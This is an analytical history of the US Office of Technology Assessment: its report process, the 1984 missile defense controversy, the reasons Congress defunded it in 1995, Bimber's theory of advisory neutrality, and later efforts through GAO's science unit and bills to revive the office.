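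When the board voted to release a report, it confirmed that OTA had considered the relevant interests and sent the work out for review, but it did not endorse the conclusions. Blair tells of a board member who voted to release a controversial study of the textile industry and the next day issued a press release attacking some of its policy options. Some people thought this hypocritical, but Blair thought the member had done both jobs properly, by judging the study fairly on the board and then speaking for the constituents who stood to lose. If board members had been required to endorse the findings, this member would probably have been forced to block the report.

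After the vote, OTA sent the report to the committees that had requested it and summaries to every member of Congress. It then released the report to the public. It also wrote one-page versions, which the staff called "Senator-sized summaries". Its analysts testified at hearings and answered questions from committee staff, often long after publication.

### Options without recommendations

OTA usually set out several policy options and their likely consequences and left the choice to Congress. Representative Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who served on its board, called OTA an "honest broker". This practice resembles Pielke's idea of an adviser who widens the range of choices.

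Accounts differ on whether OTA had to avoid making recommendations. The New York Times reported that it was not allowed to recommend a single policy (Leary, *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, 1995). Blair remembers it as a choice, and says that OTA made recommendations only in its first assessment. OTA's internal review of May 1993, *Policy Analysis at OTA*, conflicts with both accounts. Five staff members read 18 full reports, two from each of OTA's nine programs, and found explicit or implicit recommendations in seven. They found no ban in the act, and no written policy from the board or any director against recommendations, although many of their colleagues believed that one existed.

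Because OTA generally avoided making recommendations, a legislator could use a report's facts without having to accept or fight its advice. *In Memoriam* (Houghton, 1995) mentions that both defenders and opponents cited OTA's work in the debates over the North American Free Trade Agreement and Oregon's Medicaid program. Most of the congressional staff whom the reviewers interviewed thought OTA would put itself at risk if it recommended anything. But many also said that in the few cases where the evidence overwhelmingly favored one option, OTA might be obliged to say so. The reviewers judged that three of the 18 reports contained well-supported advice of this kind, including one on the transport of hazardous materials.

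The options were often the weakest part of a report. Eight of the 18 reports had little or no analysis of what the options would cost, how well they would work or what side effects they might have. Project directors most often told the reviewers that the options came from staff brainstorming or from the project director "sitting and thinking". Congressional staff agreed almost unanimously that OTA had to analyze any options it offered.

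A list of options can also favor one side without recommending anything. Only a few of the reports included an option for less federal involvement, and one outside expert criticized OTA for typically preferring federal action to markets or state governments. The reviewers thought this was partly natural for an agency serving a national legislature, but warned that such omissions could look like ideological bias. They found lapses of objectivity in seven of the 18 reports, though most of the lapses were minor, and thought one report could be accused of outright advocacy. They heard no complaint that OTA consistently favored either party. OTA's own managers had picked the reports for review, so the average OTA report may have been somewhat worse.

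### Size and influence

OTA's budget grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995. In 2019 dollars, it rose from $8.6 million to $33.4 million, peaking at $35.1 million in 1992. Congress capped OTA's staff at 143 from fiscal 1985 on, but temporary specialists brought the total to about 200. More than half of the research staff had doctorates.

With these resources OTA produced about 750 publications, including full assessments, background papers and workshop proceedings. A full assessment typically took 18 months to two years and cost about $500,000, not counting overhead. Critics later emphasized this slowness. But OTA could work faster on a narrow question when the project director already knew the subject. *Exploring the Moon and Mars*, for example, needed only about six months of one person's work.

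The largest claims about OTA's influence concern money. Graves and Schuman (2019), in *Fact Sheet*, credit its study of the Social Security Administration's computer plans with saving $368 million. They also credit its warnings about the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a federal body that subsidized substitutes for oil, with saving at least $60 billion. They do not show how either figure was calculated, and Congress might have made the same cuts anyway. Still, OTA would have cost less than $800 million in 2019 dollars even if it had received its peak budget in each of its 22 fiscal years. It would have more than covered that cost if it were responsible for just 2% of the claimed synthetic fuels savings.

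OTA's influence on legislation is easier to trace. In the 1980s Congress considered allowing more competition among electric utilities, and many utilities warned that the power system would collapse. According to Blair, OTA found that competition was technically workable if Congress introduced it carefully, and Congress later did so. The finding answered the utilities' warning but did not settle whether competition was desirable.

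When Congress was debating the Clean Air Act in the late 1980s, both sides of the committees asked OTA's analysts to model how specific provisions would affect individual states. Senator Ted Stevens called the analysts "shared staff". This help may have mattered as much as OTA's reports because it came while members were still drafting the bill. Houghton adds that one study of climate change helped Congress evaluate more than 131 pieces of legislation.

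Most of this evidence comes from people who admired OTA. Blair worked there, and Houghton led the effort to save it. None of them compares what Congress did with what it would have done without OTA's advice.

### The missile defense dispute

On March 23, 1983, President Reagan called for research aimed at eventually removing the threat of nuclear missiles. This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars." OTA expected Congress to ask about it, so it hired Ashton Carter, a former OTA employee then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and later secretary of defense, to study whether lasers and other beam weapons in space could stop a Soviet attack.

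Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, concentrated on the first minutes of a missile's flight, while its engines are burning. Destroying the missile then also destroys all its warheads, up to ten, before it can release them among decoys. The engines of the large Soviet SS-18 burned for about five minutes and stopped at a height of 300 to 400 kilometers. But studies for the Defense Department had shown that a missile about the size of the newest American one could finish burning in under a minute if it carried 25% less payload. Its engines would stop below 90 kilometers, where the atmosphere blocks some kinds of beam. The Soviet Union could therefore respond to beam weapons by building faster-burning missiles. Carter also examined other countermeasures, such as attacks on the defender's satellites.

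Carter considered separately whether such weapons could protect American cities almost perfectly and whether they could provide a more modest defense, which some experts thought would still have strategic value. He was harshest about near-perfect protection, calling the prospect "so remote" that neither the public nor policymakers should count on it.

Carter's study did not go through OTA's usual process. In November 1983, when the work was about half done, senators Larry Pressler, a Republican, and Paul Tsongas, a Democrat, asked OTA to publish it before a hearing the following April. OTA issued it as a "background paper", which did not need the board's approval. The paper cost $29,700, and OTA's director, John Gibbons, could spend up to $30,000 without asking the board. Board members received the paper on April 23, 1984, and Pressler released it the next day. OTA noted in the preface that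 a background paper was not a full assessment. But Gibbons read long passages aloud at the hearing on April 25, and newspapers and scientists treated the paper as OTA's official judgment.

The Defense Department asked OTA to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". In November the Heritage Foundation published Warner's attack. Warner argued that OTA's staff had put discrediting SDI ahead of balanced analysis. Warner also said OTA should not have hired Carter, who had co-chaired a forum for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI. Experts from the SDI office and the Los Alamos laboratory disputed the paper's technical accuracy. Warner also criticized an OTA workshop on arms control in space, where, by Warner's count, only one participant clearly sympathized with missile defense.

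The most serious charge was that OTA had revealed secrets. Carter had seen classified research, and an Army official had warned that the draft contained sensitive material that fell under other offices. OTA published it without formal clearance. Carter maintained that the important points rested on well-known physics and needed no classified details. Some senators wanted the FBI to investigate, but the bureau replied that the request had to come from OTA's board or an affected agency, and it opened no investigation. Kunkle concludes that the charges "did not hold up". OTA and the Pentagon nevertheless began drafting a standard clearance procedure for later reports.

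Gibbons asked three outside analysts to review the paper. They commended it and advised him not to withdraw it. Their support is some evidence that the paper was sound, but it was unlikely to reassure the paper's critics, because Gibbons had chosen the reviewers and Warner described them as unsympathetic to strategic defense. A panel chosen jointly by supporters and opponents of SDI would have been more convincing. OTA's advisory council told Gibbons that it was dissatisfied with the paper and did not want another like it.

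Even Warner, in the Heritage paper, praised OTA's independence and found its usual quality controls about as careful as those of the other congressional agencies. Warner was mainly concerned about publications that the board had neither requested nor reviewed.

The board had meanwhile ordered a full assessment of missile defense, which the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) published in 1985. The assessment's advisory panel included Carter, along with a Bell Labs executive and a director from Sandia, one of the national weapons laboratories. OTA's *SDI* (1988), a more technical report, followed in May of that year. OTA seemed to have recovered by then. In January 1988 the Associated Press had reported that it had largely overcome conservatives' early suspicions (Reppert (1988), in *OTA Emerges as Nonpartisan Player*).

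In April 1988 Jesse Helms, a Republican senator from North Carolina, told the Senate that OTA had been "obsessed" with proving Reagan's initiative wrong almost since he announced it, and that its work on the subject was "pernicious and distorted". By then OTA had put the question through its full process, so better procedure had not won over its fiercest critic. This fits the worry that strong partisans judge a process by its results. But Helms was one senator, and memories of the 1984 paper may have affected how opponents read the later reports.

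Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic congressman, rejected the charge of bias in 2016. He said it had been "pretty clear" to OTA that the technology would not work as claimed, "so they said so". Blair, who was at OTA during the dispute, agrees that the evidence was against the system as its supporters first imagined it. Holt's reply addresses Helms's doubts about whether OTA's science was honest, but not Warner's question about why one contractor's verdict on the president's program could appear in OTA's name without a board vote.

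## Why Congress closed the office

In November 1994 Republicans won both chambers of Congress, taking the House for the first time in 40 years. They had promised smaller government, starting with Congress itself. The House Republicans' campaign platform, the Contract with America, pledged to cut committee staff by a third. In December Senate Republicans endorsed changes to the legislative branch and aimed to cut its budget by $200 million. By the following June they were on record in favor of abolishing OTA, which cost about $22 million a year, according to the American Institute of Physics's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995).

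According to the Congressional Research Service, the House also never formally appointed its members to OTA's board, so the office began the new Congress with only the Senate half.

### The votes of 1995

Ron Packard, a California Republican, chaired the House subcommittee that wrote Congress's own budget, and his bill gave OTA no funding. The committee wrote that the Congressional Research Service or the General Accounting Office (GAO) could take over any OTA work that had to continue, and that universities and the National Academy of Sciences could supply the rest.

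When the bill reached the House floor in June 1995, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Vic Fazio, offered an amendment to keep OTA. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, proposed a cheaper version that would cut OTA's budget to $15 million, eliminate 50 of its 190 jobs and move it into the Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress.

On June 21 the House accepted Houghton's version by 228 to 201, then rejected the amended text by 213 to 214. Democrats accused Republican leaders of ignoring two members who were still trying to vote. The next day Majority Leader Dick Armey defended the procedure but conceded that many members felt their victory "had been snatched from them". The leaders agreed to set the result aside and hold another vote.

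Before the new vote, Packard told members that rescuing the office would take $16.5 million from the Library and leave a quarter of its new holdings uncatalogued. He also said Speaker Newt Gingrich strongly opposed the amendment. It passed anyway, by 220 to 204, according to the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995). Thirty-one Republicans and 189 Democrats voted for it.

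This roll call confirms that the House adopted the transfer, which later failed. The Congressional Research Service's history of OTA is inconsistent on this point. It says the transfer "was not passed", but also quotes a Senate committee report saying that the House adopted it.

The Senate Appropriations Committee kept the plan to close OTA. On July 20, Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, proposed a floor amendment to restore $15 million by cutting GAO by 1.92% and several smaller accounts by 1.12%, without cutting the Library's budget. His cosponsors included two senior Republicans, Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens. Connie Mack, the Florida Republican who chaired the Senate subcommittee, moved to table the amendment, which means to kill it without a direct vote. Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat, joined the motion. The Senate agreed by 54 to 45, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to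 Kill Technology Office* (1995). The motion would have failed if five senators had switched sides.

Negotiators from the two chambers then had to write a single bill. On July 27 they dropped the House's $15 million, according to Sternberg in *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*. Their version included $6.1 million to shut OTA down, some of it for severance pay. Members could only accept or reject the whole bill. The House accepted it on September 6 by 305 to 101 (Voteview, *104th Congress > House > Vote 624*, 1995), and the Senate followed on September 22 by 94 to 4.

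OTA closed on September 29, before the bill had become law. Its staff still had more than 30 reports to deliver to committees, according to Houghton. President Clinton vetoed the bill on October 3. He called it "a disciplined bill" and objected only that Congress was funding itself before it had funded everyone else. Congress passed an identical bill, and Clinton signed it on November 19. Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so OTA still exists in law but has no money.

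### Bias and lateness

Political bias was among the oldest charges against OTA. The reporter Donald Lambro wrote in *Fat City* (1980) that OTA's studies always matched the views of Senator Kennedy, and conservatives repeated the charge of bias over missile defense. In 2004, *Science and Congress*, published in The New Atlantis, said Republicans opposed reviving OTA mainly because they believed it had been biased.

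The House vote on June 22 seems to fit this explanation, but it fits a budget motive equally well. Of the 229 Republicans who voted, 198 opposed the rescue, compared with only five Democrats. Republican leaders also wanted OTA closed for the sake of the budget, and Packard ended his speech by asking members to support the Speaker.

Several of OTA's leading opponents praised it, and none argued that it was biased. Packard said it had "good, solid professionals". In the Senate debate, printed in the Congressional Record (1995), Reid said that OTA did "fine work". Robert Bennett, a Utah Republican, agreed that anyone who looked at OTA alone would conclude that it deserved to survive. Hollings said that nobody in the debate had criticized the quality of its work.

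This is evidence against the charge of bias being the main cause, but it does not rule it out, because legislators who need votes from an agency's admirers have good reason not to call it biased. Mack may have hinted at the charge when he held up an OTA report on health spending under "health reform", which had been Clinton's main domestic project, and said the report had little to do with technology.

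The Republicans who knew OTA best were among its defenders. Charles Grassley of Iowa, who had served on its board since 1987, called it one of the few "truly neutral" sources Congress had. Unlike most of their colleagues, board members had seen OTA's drafts, the criticism of them and OTA's replies, though they may also have been unusually fond of science before they joined.

Robert Walker, a Pennsylvania Republican who chaired the House Science Committee in 1995 and voted against the rescue, gave a different reason. He wrote in 2001 that OTA's reports too often arrived "well after the decisions had been made". Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, thought slowness was probably the most common complaint from both supporters and detractors. A full study could take almost as long as a two-year Congress, so the chair who asked for it might no longer be chair when it was finished.

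Lateness was not a prominent theme in the Senate debate, however. John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat, pointed out that OTA's staff had promptly answered questions from Congress after the nerve gas attack in Tokyo and the bombing in Oklahoma City, both in early 1995. Like bias, lateness was also an old complaint, and Congress had heard both for years while it raised OTA's budget. Old complaints may have left OTA with fewer supporters, but something else must explain why it closed when it did.

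Reid and Mack complained that OTA had published nothing on the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator that Congress canceled in 1993. Mack considered it one of the most important technologies Congress had debated in years. According to the Congressional Record, Hollings replied that committees had to request studies, and that the chairs already favored the collider and did not want a study.

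The request system shielded OTA from the charge of pursuing its own agenda. If Hollings was right, it also kept OTA from studying a question of great interest to Congress, because the people entitled to request a study had already made up their minds. This only partly excuses OTA, because its director could also initiate studies.

### Duplication

The main public argument for closing OTA was that other agencies did the same work. Packard, Mack, Reid and Bennett all made it, and it was not confined to Republicans. Jim Sasser, a Tennessee Democrat who chaired the Senate subcommittee in 1979, had said that colleagues kept raising it with him. Bennett compared government to a plant that needs pruning and said that while OTA was doing good work, the Library of Congress and GAO had built up their own ability to study technology.

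OTA's work overlapped somewhat with that of the Congressional Research Service, which had a science division, and GAO, which employed scientists and convened expert panels. But Grassley told the Senate that only 4% of GAO's staff had doctorates, few of them in science or engineering, compared with 58% of OTA's staff. He added that GAO relied on OTA's work for the technical parts of its studies.

The Senate committee also undercut the argument. It rejected the House's plan to move OTA into the Congressional Research Service because the two had "quite different" purposes, methods and governance, and it warned that a merger would substantially harm the research service. If the two agencies were that different, the research service could not easily replace OTA. The remaining candidate within Congress was GAO, whose budget was being cut by 25% over two years.

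Mack argued more broadly that Congress could get information from the whole country for free. He noted that the computer had come about without any help from OTA, but this was beside the point, since OTA's job was to advise Congress about technology, not to invent it. Roger Herdman, OTA's last director, answered the more serious part of Mack's claim by telling Sternberg that advice from the executive branch or private groups would reflect their own agendas.

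Duplication therefore explains how opponents justified the closure better than why they wanted it. If Congress had worried mainly about overlap, it would probably have decided who would take over the work, but the negotiators removed the only provision that did so.

### A cut that voters could see

Hollings thought his Senate opponents wanted "a Brownie point" for their next campaign, because they could tell voters they had abolished an entire agency. The science journalist Daniel Greenberg later blamed "political pique and boastful penny-pinching" in *Bring Back OTA*.

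OTA's cost was tiny next to the federal deficit. Hollings put the average deficit of the previous 15 years at $200 billion, about 9,000 times OTA's budget. The spending limits didn't require the closure either. Fazio noted that the House bill was already $26 million below its limit, a gap larger than OTA's entire budget, and the Senate version was $38 million below its own. Both rescue plans took their money from other accounts, so they would have saved OTA without raising total spending.

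But OTA's $22 million was also 11% of the $200 million that Republicans had promised to cut from the legislative branch. The House cut its committee staff by 33%, and GAO was shrinking from 5,150 employees to 3,865. Pete Domenici, the New Mexico Republican, said it was important for Congress to set an example by "cutting its own spending first". A party that planned to cut other people's programs could hardly exempt its own offices.

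Reid also gave a serious reason for closing one agency instead of trimming them all. He said Congress usually chokes things to death instead of killing them outright, which leaves many agencies that do not work very well. He compared OTA to a third Cadillac in the garage of a family that could no longer afford luxury cars.

The pledge best explains the timing, since it was new in 1995 and the complaints about OTA were older. But it does not explain why Congress chose to close OTA, when it could have met its target by cutting GAO or the Library more deeply, for example.

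### Many friends, few of them committed

The best-supported answer to this last question is that too few members depended on OTA. AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995) warned in July that OTA's $15 million could "fall by the wayside" without significant public support. Reid told the Senate that members' staffs depended on the Congressional Research Service to answer constituents and "did not depend" on OTA.

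OTA had supporters inside and outside Congress. It won a majority in the House and 45 votes in the Senate. The presidents of the National Academies warned that closing it would reduce the quality of advice to Congress. So did the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which represented more than 240,000 engineers.

But few of these supporters were willing to vote against the final bill over OTA. Only four senators opposed it and two did not vote, so at least 39 of the 45 who had tried to save OTA in July voted in September for the bill that closed it. They may still have cared about OTA, since the bill paid for all of Congress and legislators rarely reject a whole spending bill over one small item. Still, the negotiators had little reason to fear that the bill would fail if they dropped OTA.

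OTA mostly served committees, and only 31 legislators had ever sat on its board. OTA could be credible and legitimate to members without a chairmanship but still have little relevance to their daily work.

### Bimber's theory of neutrality

The political scientist Bruce Bimber gave the fullest explanation of why such a well-regarded agency was so easy to close. *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) argues that whether experts who work for politicians become politicized depends on how many principals they serve and how much those principals disagree.

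Experts in government need politicians for money and survival, and politicians look for signs of whose side the experts are on. A president's science advisers answer to one person, who wants help with a program and has little use for findings that help the program's opponents. Loyal advisers get more access and influence, while disloyal ones may lose their jobs. For example, the physicist Richard Garwin, who served on President Nixon's science advisory committee, testified in Congress against the supersonic airliner that Nixon supported. Nixon abolished the committee in 1973.

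An agency of Congress answers to two parties, two chambers and dozens of committees that want different things. A report slanted toward one committee chair may anger another who also has a say over the agency's budget, and an election can put the minority party in control. The agency does best if all of them can see that it favors none. In Bimber's theory, the agency therefore stays neutral in order to survive, which does not require unusually virtuous staff.

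Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that any principal can close an agency, and that each has a 5% chance of doing so in a given year. Slanted reports reduce this chance to 2% for a principal who likes the slant and raise it to 20% for one who does not. If the agency has a single principal who likes the slant, slanting its reports lowers its risk of closure from 5% to 2%. If it has two rival principals who act independently, slanting its reports toward one of them raises the risk from 9.75% to 21.6%.

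OTA's history fits Bimber's theory fairly well. After the early disputes over Kennedy's influence, John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, kept OTA from endorsing legislative proposals. By 1991, a joint project of the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution described OTA as "highly credible" to members of both parties, largely because it avoided firm stands on policy, as quoted in Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise*. But Gibbons's own judgment or the professional habits of scientists might have produced the same result, and OTA's history alone is not enough to distinguish these causes from the one Bimber proposes.

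The strategy also had a drawback, because a report both sides could cite gave neither side a special reason to fight for the agency that wrote it. Kunkle made a similar point in 1995, writing that OTA had to avoid controversy to earn its reputation and so risked "becoming invisible".

Bimber wrote that OTA's part in making policy was "not as well formalized or institutionalized as that of its sibling agencies", the three others that advised Congress. This difference was important in the 1995 budget debate.

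| Agency | What it supplied | What happened in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| OTA | About 50 major reports a year, mostly for committees | Congress closed it |
| Congressional Research Service | About 11,000 reports a year, and answers for any member's office | The Senate committee protected it from a merger with OTA |
| GAO | Audits of federal programs and hundreds of reports a year | Congress cut its budget by 25% over two years |
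| Congressional Budget Office | Cost estimates that Congress needs to apply its own laws | The Senate bill raised its budget by $2.6 million |

No law depended on OTA's reports, whereas a law passed earlier in 1995 could not work without cost estimates from the Congressional Budget Office. The law was meant to limit the costs that Congress imposes on states and cities without paying for them. Minutes after the House voted to save OTA, William Clinger, a Pennsylvania Republican, proposed moving about $1.1 million from a folklife center at the Library of Congress to the budget office. He said that without good estimates, "we lose the legislation".

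The budget office also had to be neutral among many principals, yet the bill that closed OTA increased its funding. So neutrality alone does not make an agency dispensable. An agency seems to be in danger when it is neutral and Congress can do its regular work without it. Guston's argument that answering to two sides makes an organization more stable similarly requires that both sides regularly need what it supplies.

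Bimber's theory also suggests why the office was vulnerable in 1995. Neutrality protects an agency when many committees share power over it, but that year the Speaker and a united majority took much of that power, at least over the budget. Because the office had avoided loyalty to any party, it could not ask the new leaders for help in return for past support.

### Could OTA have saved itself?

One reading is that OTA would have survived if it had been more balanced. This is plausible because the Senate margin was small. The 1984 missile defense paper and the policy options that leaned toward federal action gave conservatives real grounds for complaint, and five senators might have voted differently if OTA had avoided both. As AIP noted before the vote, a Senate win would have put OTA in a much stronger position with the negotiators.

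But it is hard to find senators who would have voted differently if OTA had been better balanced. Bennett thought OTA did good work but voted to close it, as did Reid, who had used it himself. By the 1990s OTA's reputation was about as good as an agency's could be in a divided Congress, and a better one would not have answered the argument that Congress could manage without it.

Cato Unbound suggests that a less neutral OTA might have survived with the support of one party, but this seems unlikely. Democrats controlled the House throughout OTA's existence before 1995, so an OTA allied with Republicans would probably have lost its funding much earlier, and one allied with Democrats would have been an even easier target in 1995.

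On a stricter reading, nothing within OTA's control would have saved it. The pledge to cut Congress's budget came from an election, the Speaker opposed the rescue, and nearly all the Republican negotiators seemed to want OTA gone. Only Congress could give OTA a role in the law. This reading explains more of the record than the first, but it probably goes too far. OTA could have spent less on long studies and more on quick answers for ordinary members, which might have won it five more senators. But that would have made it more like the Congressional Research Service, and the charge of duplication would have been harder to answer.

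OTA's closure shows that a reputation for neutral and competent work is not enough to keep an advisory body open. But a single case cannot show how often such bodies close, or how a different OTA would have fared in the same Congress. Nor can it show that neutrality caused the closure, since OTA was also small, slow, expensive per report and distant from most members.

Other evidence could help distinguish the two readings. If bias was decisive, members whose causes had suffered from OTA's findings should have voted against it more often than party colleagues with similar records on spending. Private letters and memos from late 1994 should also mention particular reports. If OTA's conduct made little difference, the leaders should have chosen to close it mainly because of its size and lack of routine duties, and similar agencies with no history of controversy should have been closed too.

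There is some evidence of this last kind. The same Congress ended funding for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a small nonpartisan body that advised federal agencies on their procedures and had been in no dispute like OTA's over missile defense. The timing is further evidence, since Senate Republicans endorsed their package of cuts within weeks of the election, which left little time for a fresh review of OTA's work. But neither fact shows what the leaders already believed about OTA when they included it in the cuts.

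## What replaced the office in Congress and in other parliaments

Congress named no successor when it closed OTA. GAO, which Congress renamed the Government Accountability Office in 2004, gradually took over part of the work. Several European parliaments had meanwhile set up their own offices, not all of them modeled on OTA.

| Body | Who controls it | Who can ask for work | Speed | Does it recommend? | After changes of power |
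|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO's science unit (2019) | GAO's head, whom the president nominates for 15 years | Congress by law, committee chairs and senior minority members | Explainers are quick, but GAO's first assessment took about a year | It offers options | Still open, but its parent agency is under attack |
| Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (1989) | A board of members from both houses, with outside scientists | Members and committees suggest topics, and the board chooses | A few months | No | Open after the changes of 1997, 2010 and 2024 |
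| German parliament's technology assessment office (1990) | The research committee, which hires an outside institute | Any committee or party group, through the research committee | Usually a year or more | It offers options | Open after the changes of 1998, 2005, 2021 and 2025 |
| Danish Board of Technology (mid-1980s) | Its own board | The board chose, after inviting suggestions | Months of preparation for a conference of a few days | Its citizen panels did | Lost its public funding after the change of 2011 |

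### The slow start at GAO

After 1995 Congress at first asked the National Academies for more studies, but the Congressional Research Service reports that its use of the Academies soon fell back to the earlier level. In 2001 the negotiators on Congress's own budget told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment. Three senators asked for a study of border control, and GAO agreed to examine biometrics, which identify people by physical traits such as fingerprints. GAO followed its normal audit procedures and consulted 35 outside experts through the National Academies. It published its report in November 2002, after the June 15 date by which Congress had wanted the results.

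Congress liked the idea but was reluctant to pay for it. In 2004 the House rejected a proposal to give GAO $30 million for a technology assessment center, and bills to write the task into law died in committee. A Senate committee wanted GAO to do only assessments that leaders of both chambers supported. This would have made it hard for one side to order a slanted study, but would also have let either side block a study it found awkward.

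GAO's technology assessments became permanent in 2008. Some years later, Sadowski and Guston, in *Technology Assessment in the USA*, counted only seven reports since 2002. They thought individual reports had been well received but the function was "somewhat lost within a larger, non-technical organization". By the end of 2019, GAO had published 16 reports, fewer than one a year.

### The science unit since 2019

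In January 2019, at Congress's urging, GAO created a separate unit called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. It started with 49 people and planned to have 70 by the end of that fiscal year and eventually as many as 140, if Congress asked for enough work. In an article for The Hill soon after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, GAO said the team had tripled in three years, which would be about 150 people if GAO was counting from the original 49.

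The unit's present size is less clear. Orice Williams Brown, GAO's acting head, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2026 that GAO as a whole had funding for 3,353 full-time positions that year, but gave no separate figure for the unit. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, Brown (2026) also warned that GAO would have to shrink to 3,210 positions even if Congress granted its requested 5.9% increase.

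The unit's output has grown a great deal. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) lists 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers. It also reports more than 90 technical consultations with Congress in 2024. Brown named 44 assessments that the agency had finished or was working on since 2019. Of the eight with AI in their titles, five cover particular uses, such as drug development, medical diagnosis and cybersecurity, and three cover generative AI. One of those three, published in 2025, examines generative AI's effects on people and the environment. The unit also published a two-page explainer on AI agents in September 2025.

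This design partly answers the complaints about OTA. A senior minority member can go to GAO directly, whereas requests to OTA had to go through a chair or the board. GAO regularly works for the chair or senior minority member of more than 90% of standing committees. It also answered over 640 requests for technical help from members in fiscal 2025, mostly on subjects other than technology. As a result, many more legislators have a reason to value GAO than ever had one to value OTA.

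But GAO is an agency of auditors, who are used to checking a program against a standard and recommending corrections. Its technology assessments instead offer policy options, which require a different kind of judgment. Graves and Schuman, who have long argued for a new OTA, wondered in 2019 "whether GAO's culture will be able to adapt", especially to questions about values and the more distant future. But GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, says in *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) that the unit can now meet "almost any congressional S&T need".

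### Trouble at the parent agency

The greatest danger to the unit has come from a dispute over federal spending rather than technology. GAO also judges whether presidents are lawfully spending the money Congress has approved, and it has repeatedly found that the Trump administration was not. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, replied that GAO "has become hyper partisan" (Krawzak 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*).

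In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28, along party lines, to cut GAO's budget by nearly half, as Roll Call's *House appropriators approve Legislative Branch bill with GAO cuts* (2025) reported. Gene Dodaro, then GAO's head, warned that the agency would have to drop work that committees had requested, do only what the law required, and cut back its investment in science and technology. The final budget stayed flat at $811.9 million. For fiscal 2027 the committee again voted 34 to 28, this time to cut the budget to $611.9 million, according to Roll Call.

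No law requires the science unit to exist, and Dodaro's warning shows why that matters. Congress created the unit through instructions attached to budget bills, and GAO could shrink it without breaking any law. NSCEB, a congressional commission on biotechnology, has drafted a bill to change this. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would put the unit into law for ten years and give it $13.4 million a year, less than 2% of GAO's present appropriation. In July 2026 the commission was still looking for members of Congress to sponsor the bill.

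GAO's leadership is also in dispute. The agency's head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term, so that no president can expect to replace a critic. A 1980 law requires a commission of ten congressional leaders from both parties to recommend at least three candidates to the president. *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026) reports that the commission agreed on eight names in 1981, and President Reagan chose one of them. The next two commissions could not agree, so each party sent its own list. President Clinton then nominated David Walker, the only person known to be on both parties' lists and Clinton's own.

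Dodaro's term ended in 2025, and this time the commission did not meet. On November 16, 2026, President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, Vought's deputy for management. Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the responsible Senate committee, said that Democrats had known about the vacancy for months and could have submitted a list, as they had under President Obama. Ueland said he would use independent judgment. Democrats and more than 20 former inspectors general were not reassured, because he would be judging the conduct of his own former office.

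The committee approved Ueland by 8 votes to 7 on December 1. But Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican from North Carolina, kept the nomination out of a package of appointments that the Senate planned to confirm together (Heckman, 2026, *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation*). According to *GAO Watchdog* (Anderson, 2026), Tillis objected mainly to the abandonment of the usual selection process and thought Ueland might well have won confirmation under it. As of December 5 the nomination was still pending, but Senate leaders had not found time for a separate vote.

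If Ueland is confirmed, Democrats would have reason to wonder who was choosing the science unit's questions, even though its staff and methods might not change. A unit that assesses AI can therefore lose legitimacy because of a dispute over foreign aid or canceled grants.

### Attempts to revive OTA

The Congressional Research Service pointed out in April 2020 that Congress could in principle reopen OTA by funding it and appointing a new board, because the office's act was still in force. Congress had done something similar for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which it also stopped funding in 1995. That body reopened in 2009 with $1.5 million and was receiving $3.1 million ten years later.

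OTA's supporters have tried repeatedly to revive it. In December 2015 Bill Foster, a physicist and Illinois Democrat, and 14 other members asked the Speaker to restore its funding. Ambrose (2016), in *Another Physicist Congressman Attempts to Revive the Office of Technology Assessment*, notes that two of the 15 were Republicans. They came closest in 2019. The House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million that May, according to Behrens (2019) in *Congress Bolstering Its Access to S&T Expertise*. The full House kept the money in its bill for fiscal 2020, but the final act dropped it. Adjusted for inflation, the $6 million was less than a fifth of OTA's funding in its last full year.

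Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a bill in the same Congress to update OTA's design and rename it. It had 51 cosponsors, including one Republican, and the next two versions had 31 and 11. The Senate version was more bipartisan because Tillis sponsored it with a Democrat, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Offer Bill to Revive Office of Tech Assessment*. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats again asked for $6 million. Late that year, Takano's office told Duffany that it still planned to reintroduce the bill, but Tillis's staff had said he did not intend to sponsor it again.

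GAO's growth probably explains part of this decline. The more GAO did, the easier it became to argue that a new OTA would duplicate its work. Duplication was also the main public argument for closing the old one.

A study that Congress ordered in 2018 shows the same effect. The National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), a nonprofit that advises governments on management, examined whether Congress needed a separate science adviser. Its 2019 report found that Congress was losing the people who could use advice, which could limit the value of additional reports. Committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015, and the number of hearings fell by 63% over roughly the same period.

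NAPA therefore recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service, and adding a small Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor. The new office would help committees hire scientists and watch for coming developments. NAPA did not evaluate bringing back OTA, because it thought Congress had already chosen GAO for the job. Panel member Michael McCord told a House committee that a revived OTA would not be a terrible idea, but that "for 25 years Congress has chosen not to do that".

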